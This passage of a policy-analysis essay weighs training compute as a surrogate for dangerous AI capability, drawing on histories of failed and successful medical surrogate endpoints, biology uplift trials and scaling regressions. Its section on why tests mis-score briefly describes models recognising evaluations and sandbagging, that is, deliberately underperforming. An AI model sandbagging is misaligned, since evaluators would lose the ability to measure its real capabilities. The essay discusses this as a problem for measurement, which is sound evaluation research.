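Pathway 3 is probably the most dangerous of the four for an AI regulator. A drug regulator who misses an effect rejects a useful medicine, but an AI regulator who does so while tracking compute overlooks a dangerous model, such as one that gained much of its capability from improvements made after pre-training.

### Plausible mechanisms without trials

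After a heart attack, many patients have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are several times as likely as others to die suddenly, usually because the heart's rhythm breaks down altogether. In 1985 and 1986 the FDA approved two drugs that suppress the extra beats very effectively, flecainide and encainide, for people with dangerous or troublesome rhythms. Doctors also gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors with mild symptoms or none, hoping to prevent sudden death.

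The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs prevented deaths. All the patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main trial, where half took a drug and half a placebo. So the surrogate had already responded in everyone the trial compared. The investigators expected so little harm that they originally planned a statistical test only for benefit.

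The trial's investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The main explanation is that the drugs can themselves set off lethal rhythms in a damaged heart (pathway 4). Pathway 1 may also have contributed, since extra beats are partly just a sign of the heart damage.

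The error lasted about three and a half years after flecainide's approval. The drugs affected the surrogate as doctors expected, so only a trial that counted deaths could have exposed it. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had looked safer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

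Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, failed in a similar way but before reaching the market. It raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol that is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and lowers LDL, the "bad" kind. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) compared torcetrapib plus a statin with the statin alone in 15,067 people. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in those taking torcetrapib. But 93 of them died, compared with 59 of those taking only the statin.

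Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, so pathway 4 is at least part of the explanation. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, a little over two years after it began. The company had tested the drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths before any regulator approved it, so the drug harmed only trial volunteers, whom a safety board was monitoring.

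In both cases, a strong correlation and a plausible biological explanation had persuaded experts that the surrogate would work. Training compute has somewhat better support as a surrogate than extra heartbeats had in 1985, because scaling laws come from experiments, not just correlations. But those experiments measured prediction error, which is itself a surrogate for dangerous capability.

### Confirmation that came late

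Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Miller et al., 2007) reports a trial of the drug in 722 patients. Adding it to chemotherapy doubled median progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but in February 2008 the agency granted accelerated approval based on progression-free survival.

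In the two confirmatory trials that mattered most to the FDA, AVADO and RIBBON-1, bevacizumab added only about one to three months of progression-free survival, depending on the dose and the chemotherapy, and did not lengthen patients' lives. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) links the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment, which is pathway 4. The FDA moved to withdraw the approval in December 2010, and Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed. The approval ended in November 2011, three years and nine months after it began.

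People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues often cited this as a case where accelerated approval worked as intended. That is reasonable, since the trials took place and the FDA acted on the results. But the evidence left some room for judgment, and European regulators kept bevacizumab approved for breast cancer in combination with paclitaxel, the chemotherapy used in the first trial.

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early, and it took 12 years to correct that decision. The surrogate was birth before 37 weeks, and the true endpoint was death or serious illness in the baby. *Prevention of Recurrent Preterm Delivery by 17 Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate* (Meis et al., 2003) had found that, in a trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo.

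The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and did not report results until 2019. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. In the Makena group, 5.6% of babies died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

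None of Fleming and DeMets's four pathways explains this well, because in the larger trial the drug did not even improve the surrogate. The first trial's placebo group had an unusually high rate of preterm birth, so the apparent benefit may have been due to chance or limited to the women in that trial. A surrogate can help only if researchers have correctly measured the treatment's effect on it.

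Aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of about 1,640 patients each and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The fuller data showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial and 2% faster in the other. In November 2020 none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that this was enough evidence of effectiveness, and FDA staff told them the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

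In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on the basis of amyloid after all. Three of the advisers resigned. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only for patients enrolled in further studies. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory trial in January 2024, two and a half years after the approval, and no one had yet established whether the drug helped patients.

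Amyloid may have some value as a surrogate. In a trial of 1,795 patients, a later antibody, lecanemab, removed most of the amyloid and slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Pathway 2 would produce this combination of a large effect on the surrogate and a small effect on patients if amyloid is only one of several things that damage the brain. The weaker part of the FDA's decision was using a surrogate when it already had two large trials of the true endpoint. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that people in the field regard this kind of "salvage option" as a bad sign for a drug.

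### Surrogates that worked

Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers relied on blood counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Low counts predicted illness and death, and the drug zidovudine (AZT) raised the counts. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, followed 1,749 infected people and compared starting zidovudine at once with waiting until symptoms appeared. Starting at once raised CD4 counts, but 92% of those patients were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

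Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, proved much more useful. Hammer and colleagues (1997) added indinavir, one of the new protease inhibitors, to two older drugs in a trial of 1,156 patients. The three drugs together suppressed the virus far better than the two older ones alone. In less than a year, 6% of patients on the combination developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. Researchers from the FDA, industry and universities pooled data from many trials and found that patients whose viral load fell further and stayed down longer were less likely to get worse. In 1997 the FDA began moving towards accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for ordinary approval.

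The statistical case was incomplete even then. The HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group (2000) analysed 16 trials and found that each tenfold fall in viral load was associated with about half the risk of AIDS or death for an individual patient. It had much less precise evidence on whether a drug's effect on viral load predicted its effect on disease. But the biology made the surrogate unlikely to fail. HIV causes AIDS, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, which rules out pathways 1 to 3. Pathway 4 remained possible because the drugs had serious side effects, but untreated AIDS was so deadly that the benefit usually far exceeded the harm.

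LDL cholesterol took longer to confirm as a surrogate. The FDA approved the first statin, lovastatin, in 1987 because it lowered LDL, even though clofibrate, an older cholesterol-lowering drug, had increased deaths in a large World Health Organization trial in the 1970s. Confirmation came seven years later, from a Scandinavian trial that compared simvastatin, another statin, with placebo in 4,444 patients with heart disease. Simvastatin reduced LDL by 35%, and over about five years 8% of the patients taking it died, compared with 12% of those taking placebo.

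Later trials measured the relationship between LDL cholesterol and cardiovascular disease unusually precisely. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) combined data on about 170,000 people in 26 statin trials and found that each reduction in LDL of one millimole per litre (about 39 milligrams per decilitre) lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 22%. Blood pressure has comparable support as a surrogate.

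When the FDA approved lovastatin in 1987, it did not know that statins would save lives. The decision was similar to its approvals of flecainide and encainide, but this one turned out well.

### Why a surrogate can hold for one class of drug and fail for another

A drug affects patients through the surrogate, such as LDL cholesterol, and through everything else it does in the body. Drugs of the same class tend to share both kinds of effect, so trials of several statins are good evidence about the next statin. A drug from another class can produce the same change in LDL but have different side effects, or it can produce that change by altering what the LDL measurement represents.

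Silverman and colleagues (2016) compared ways of lowering LDL across 49 trials with about 312,000 participants. Statins make liver cells display more of the receptors that remove LDL from the blood, and several other treatments do the same by other means. For each millimole per litre reduction in LDL, statins reduced major vascular events by 23% and the other receptor-based treatments reduced them by 25%. LDL therefore remains quite a good surrogate when a new drug works through the same receptors.

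It did not carry over to torcetrapib. Patients in the torcetrapib trial began with an LDL of about 80 milligrams per decilitre, so a fall of 25% was about half a millimole. The statin trials would predict roughly

1 − 0.78^0.5 ≈ 0.12

or 12% fewer events. In fact, major cardiovascular events rose by 25%. Companies went on to test three more drugs that block CETP:

| Drug (year of results) | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Main cardiovascular outcome, drug vs control |
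|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (2007) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 6.2% vs 5.0% |
| Dalcetrapib (2012) | 15,871 | about +30 to 40% | little change | 8.3% vs 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib (2017) | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 12.9% vs 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib (2017) | 30,449 | +104% | about −17% | 10.8% vs 11.8% |

Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL without any benefit, which suggests that HDL fails by pathway 1 and is mainly a sign of good health. The drug also lowered LDL, which should have helped. One explanation is that patients took it for only about two years. Another, supported by genetic studies, is that CETP inhibitors given with a statin reduce the cholesterol inside LDL particles more than they reduce the number of particles, and the number seems to matter more. If so, the laboratory measured LDL cholesterol correctly, but the same fall no longer implied the same reduction in risk.

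CD4 counts failed as a surrogate in a similar way. They rise when antiretroviral drugs suppress HIV, and patients do better. Interleukin-2 raises them directly by making the cells multiply. In ESPRIT, a trial of 4,111 people with HIV, most of whom were also taking antiretroviral drugs, it raised the average count by about 160 cells per microlitre but did not reduce serious infections or deaths. The extra cells apparently did not protect patients the way cells preserved by controlling the virus do.

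Even blood pressure can mislead as a surrogate. The ALLHAT trial compared doxazosin with an older diuretic in more than 24,000 people with high blood pressure. The two drugs lowered blood pressure almost equally, but patients on doxazosin had about twice the rate of heart failure, and in 2000 the investigators stopped the doxazosin part of the trial.

The usual surrogate for diabetes drugs is blood sugar. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes how rosiglitazone won approval in the United States in 1999 and Europe in 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, the RECORD trial of 4,447 patients and several combined analyses found more hospital stays for heart failure, no cardiovascular benefit, and a possible increase in heart attacks. In 2010, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA severely restricted it. The FDA later lifted most of its restrictions after a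 review of RECORD found less cause for concern about heart attacks.

### How well cancer surrogates track survival

Oncology has more evidence on surrogates than any other field, because cancer trials routinely record both tumour growth and survival. Prasad and colleagues (2015) collected 65 published estimates of how strongly treatment effects on a surrogate correlated with effects on overall survival. They classed 52% of the correlations as low (0.7 or less), 25% as medium and 23% as high (0.85 or more).

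The best surrogates predict outcomes well. In 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, with 20,898 patients, Sargent and colleagues (2005) found a correlation of 0.92 between treatment effects on survival without a recurrence and effects on overall survival. In breast cancer, a popular surrogate is the complete disappearance of the tumour after drug treatment before surgery. Cortazar and colleagues (2014) found that, in 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared died at about a third of the rate of the others. But the trial-level R² between treatment effects on tumour disappearance and effects on overall survival was just 0.24, so a drug's success in clearing tumours was a poor guide to whether it would lengthen life.

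According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, cancer surrogates usually predict outcomes for individual patients but less often predict the effects of treatments. This gap can arise without any special tumour biology, through the direct effects and shared causes that VanderWeele's questions cover, or because doctors change a patient's treatment when they see the surrogate change.

Some mismatches between surrogate results and survival arise from how trials work. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, which can hide a real survival benefit. Measurement can also make a drug look better than it is. Everolimus added 6.5 months of progression-free survival in a breast cancer trial but produced no demonstrable gain in overall survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that frailer patients may have left the everolimus group early because of side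 effects. Researchers stop counting such patients from the day they leave, so the remaining patients would look healthier than the full group was.

The approval record is mixed too. Kim and Prasad (2015) looked at 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA based on surrogates from 2008 to 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for 5, had failed to show it for 18, and had not settled the question for the other 13. A trial can miss a real benefit, especially if the trial is small. Even full approval doesn't mean a drug has been shown to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a finding that a third of the cancer drugs first approved on progression-free survival from 2013 to 2017, and later converted to full approval, had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

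Surrogates are also common outside accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a news article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a *JAMA* study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates, so they did not require drugmakers to confirm the benefit later, as accelerated approval does.

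### How accelerated approval works now

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 278 accelerated approvals up to 2021. Half of these became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. The system's main weakness was that companies already selling a drug had little reason to hurry with a confirmatory trial that might end its sales. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation had trials past their original completion dates.

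Later that year, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and enrolment has begun. If patients would be especially reluctant to join or stay once they could get the drug outside the trial, the FDA may require enrolment to be complete. Companies must report progress about every 180 days. Under another draft, from December 2024, a drug cannot get accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible, according to RAPS.

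Withdrawals seem to have become faster. The average time to withdrawal for cancer uses fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. When the manufacturer of the myeloma drug Pepaxto contested its withdrawal, the FDA finished the process in seven months under its new powers.

These reforms address late confirmation more than weak surrogates. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly increased dystrophin, the protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff had thought dystrophin levels of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to help, but levels in the trials stayed below 1%. The manufacturer, Sarepta, won similar approvals for related drugs, and in November 2025 it published confirmatory results for two of them. After 96 weeks,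 patients on the drugs showed no statistically significant advantage in climbing stairs over those on placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval.

In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, announced that the agency would compare the surrogates behind past accelerated approvals with what later happened to patients (BioCentury, *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words*, 2025). The comparison would give regulators direct evidence of which surrogates to trust, but Tidmarsh left the agency a few days later.

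For very rare diseases, the FDA has moved in the other direction. In February 2026 it proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway that would let some drugs bypass certain trial requirements where a randomised trial is not feasible, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Unveils New Framework to Speed Ultra-Rare Drug Approvals* (2026). In October the FDA began a wider review of its evidence rules for rare diseases. When a disease has only a handful of patients, a plausible mechanism may be the best evidence available. Flecainide and encainide also had a plausible mechanism, but it could have been tested before doctors prescribed the drugs widely, because there were enough heart-attack survivors for a trial.

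## How is dangerous AI capability measured?

Every method of validating a surrogate needs data on the true endpoint. Trials could confirm that lowering LDL cholesterol helps patients because heart attacks and deaths are easy to define and common enough to count. Dangerous capability has no such obvious measurement. Evaluators instead have tests at different points along a chain from compute to harm:

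training compute → prediction error → general benchmark scores → dangerous-capability tests → real help to a malicious or careless user → harm

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the chain:

| Link | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Compute to prediction error | Controlled experiments that train many models by the same method |
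| Prediction error to general benchmark scores | Many observations, but success at a particular task is hard to forecast |
| General scores to dangerous-capability tests | Scores on both kinds of test for many models, mostly in biology and cybersecurity |
| Dangerous-capability tests to real help | A few trials with human participants, most of them small or done entirely on a computer |
| Real help to harm | Forecasts and expert judgment |

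Dangerous-capability tests try to measure the true endpoint, and trials of real help come closest to observing it.

### General ability

The evaluation group METR summarises a model's general ability as a *time horizon*. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run the model on the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model has a two-hour horizon if it finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks and half of the two-hour tasks but fails most day-long ones.

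The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, a model three units better scores 95%, and a model four units better scores 98%. Near the top, a large gain in capability hardly changes the score, and researchers then call the benchmark *saturated*. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave Ho and colleagues a single scale, on which they could compare models that had never taken the same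 test.

The index is calculated without any information about training compute. If compute were an input, the index would correlate with it automatically, and that correlation would not be evidence that compute is a valid surrogate.

The index also agrees fairly well with METR's measure. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, R² was 0.85. Their conversion gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and about three hours for GPT-5 (2025). The two measures therefore probably capture much the same thing, but neither was designed to measure danger.

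Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Given their index scores, Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse than expected on one that uses images. A model could also be much better or worse at virology than at everything else. It might be worse, for instance, if its developer removed virology papers from the training data. Such cases may be uncommon, since many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across domains, according to METR's (2026) commentary on laboratory trials.

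### Tests of dangerous knowledge and skill

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 58%, compared with an expert average of 22%.

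These scores measure knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The report omits the 172 of the test's 279 questions that include images, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full test.

Longer tests require a model to plan a whole process. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that Anthropic gave it, just above the company's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. But automatic grading becomes less reliable as tasks become more realistic. Anthropic plans to stop using a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The test's grader may reject designs that could work and accept ones that would never produce a functioning virus.

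Models do less well at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave models the records available at the time, and asked what experiment to do next. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Still, a model that knows far more virology than most virologists may be only mediocre at guiding someone through an experiment.

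In cybersecurity, evaluators can test the dangerous act more directly, because a computer network built for testing works much like a real one. In a *capture-the-flag* test, the model must exploit a weakness in a program or website to find a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must complete many such steps in sequence. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. However, ranges often lack alert human defenders, so success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded company.

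Developers also ask experts to rate a model's help directly. The biologists who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it zero. With so few raters, such scores can't distinguish between models that differ only modestly.

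In tests of the next version, Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on difficult biological scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 27 of 32 participants thought their task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Yet graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next danger threshold, but complains that it is unclear what score would have done so. Without an agreed cut-off, nobody can calculate how many dangerous models a compute threshold catches.

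### Does AI help people in practice?

Some trials measure *uplift*, the difference in performance between people who have access to AI and people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet.

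Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most experts had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out. The forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the virologists among them predicted 40%.

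With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a considerable benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit seems more likely than none.

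*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, with models from the same period. The study gave biology novices eight sets of questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes that comparison less impressive. The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds, but the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

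*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from designs as different as those of the two studies, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the value of hands-on skill. A later analysis of Active Site's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), supports the warning. It examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces. Many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

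That raises the success rate at the hands-on step from 21% to 41%. The higher figure probably overstates novices' ability somewhat, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice would have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is decent evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones.

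Uplift also depends on who receives it. A lone novice may understand the instructions and still fail at the laboratory work, while an organised group can divide the work among people with different skills. A state laboratory may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but a small gain could matter more there. Active Site tested only novices working alone. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

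Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test, but setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while the participants were still working.

### Why a test can give the wrong score

A model's score depends on *elicitation*, or how well testers draw out its abilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could bring out knowledge that a model had failed to use. Giving a model more computation while it works can also raise its score.

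Refusals cause a different error. Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero when it refused one of the long virology tasks, so its score reflects its safeguards as well as its capability. Anthropic avoids most of this error by running many of its biology tests on a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thought this too rare to affect its conclusions.

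Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and might then behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately do badly (*sandbagging*). Experiments in 2024 showed that language models could follow instructions to fail questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. It is harder to establish whether models do this of their own accord on biology tests, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

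These errors may affect some models more than others, which would make them a bigger problem for validating compute. Developers of the largest models can afford the most careful testing, which would make the link between compute and danger look stronger than it is. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, the link would look weaker, just as the link between blood pressure and stroke would if the cuff read too low in the patients with the highest pressure. Saturation also makes the link look weaker, because models of very different ability all score near the maximum. It also makes serious danger harder to rule out. A benchmark could help do that while models did worse than experts, but METR points out that a score above the experts' leaves the question open.

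### Capability, risk and harm

Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on who can use it, what they intend and what safeguards it has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model and therefore the same training compute. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Training compute cannot distinguish the risks of the two products. This is a reason not to use compute to decide which safeguards a product needs, but it is not evidence against compute as a surrogate for capability.

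The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are a workable compromise. Capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, it says, but AI lacks the data needed to set limits on risk directly. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight because they have records of past failures.

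Severe harm is also too rare to count. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. If those were the true yearly risks, a century without such an outbreak would have a probability of

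0.997^100 ≈ 74% or 0.993^100 ≈ 50%

so even a hundred years of records would probably not reveal which was right. Lesser harms, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, are frequent enough to study. But using them to judge the danger of a catastrophe would mean relying on another surrogate.

### Benchmark scores as surrogates

Benchmark scores are also surrogates, because researchers use them in place of evidence that a model helps people in practice. They can fail in the same ways as medical surrogates. Interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts in people with HIV without protecting them. Similarly, training a model on questions that resemble a benchmark could raise its score without making it more useful in a laboratory.

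Compute can be only weakly correlated with harm even if the early links in the chain are strong. Suppose each of the five links has a correlation of 0.8, and each step depends only on the one before it. Compute would then have a correlation of 0.8^2 = 0.64 with general benchmark scores, but only 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 with harm. If a step can also depend on other things that affect earlier steps, even the direction of the correlation between compute and harm is uncertain. For example, two consecutive links can each have a correlation of 0.7 while the things at either end have no correlation.

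A study that compares compute with general benchmark scores therefore tests the first two links together, and one that uses virology or cyber tests adds the third. Uplift trials could extend the comparison to real help, but only if they measured different models separately and the compute used to train each was known. Active Site's participants could switch between models from three companies, so the trial produced one estimate for all the models combined, which can't be matched to a particular amount of compute.

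## How well does training compute predict capability across models?

Researchers can measure the individual-level association between training compute and benchmark scores across hundreds of models, but they cannot yet compare compute with real harm. Compute predicts general ability well when models differ a thousandfold in compute, but much less well when they differ by a factor of two or three. It predicts particular dangerous skills less reliably, because those also depend heavily on a model's training data.

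### Within and between model families

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 existing models from 21 families, where a family is a group of models that one developer trains by the same method at several sizes. The study combined scores on eight benchmarks into a few underlying measures of ability, the first of which captured nearly 80% of the variation in the scores.

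Within each of the 12 plotted families, this main measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² of at least 0.94. The close fits are a little less impressive because many families have only three to five models, and a line easily fits so few points. The slopes also differed widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. Compute therefore predicts a model's ability much less precisely when its family is unknown.

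Some of the difference between families comes from their training data and design. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the scores of 92 open models on 12 benchmarks, first from size and amount of training text alone, then with details of architecture and data as well. Adding these details improved the predictions by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The share of computer code in the training data was one of the details that mattered.

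### A regression on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate compute's contribution to capability from that of other factors. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and many were modified versions of the same base models.

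Their regression has the form

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and stops gains near the top of the scale from looking smaller than they are. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, ν depends on its developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so a model that scores 30% would be expected to score about 49% with ten times the compute.

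The slope alone does not show how much of the difference between models is due to compute, because compute, date and developer are correlated. For example, large companies use more compute and may also have better methods. Mertens and colleagues divided R² among these factors with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R² when added.

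Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, developer alone explains 25%, and both together explain 50%. If compute enters first, it gets 40 percentage points and developer gets the remaining 10. If developer enters first, each gets 25. Averaging over the two orders gives compute 32.5 points and developer 17.5, which add up to 50.

In real data, Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 32% of the variation in capability across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. Developer accounted for 14% to 18% in these two samples, and for up to 34% when they split the major developers' models by compute. Release date accounted for only 3% to 10%. Differences between individual models accounted for the remaining 32% to 47%.

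| Sample | Models | Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | R² of the whole regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The slope for the major developers' larger models, which are closest to the legal thresholds, is less than half the slope for their smaller ones.

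Dividing a developer's effect by the slope converts it into an amount of compute. Microsoft's effect was 1.407, which gives

10^(1.407 / 0.789) ≈ 61

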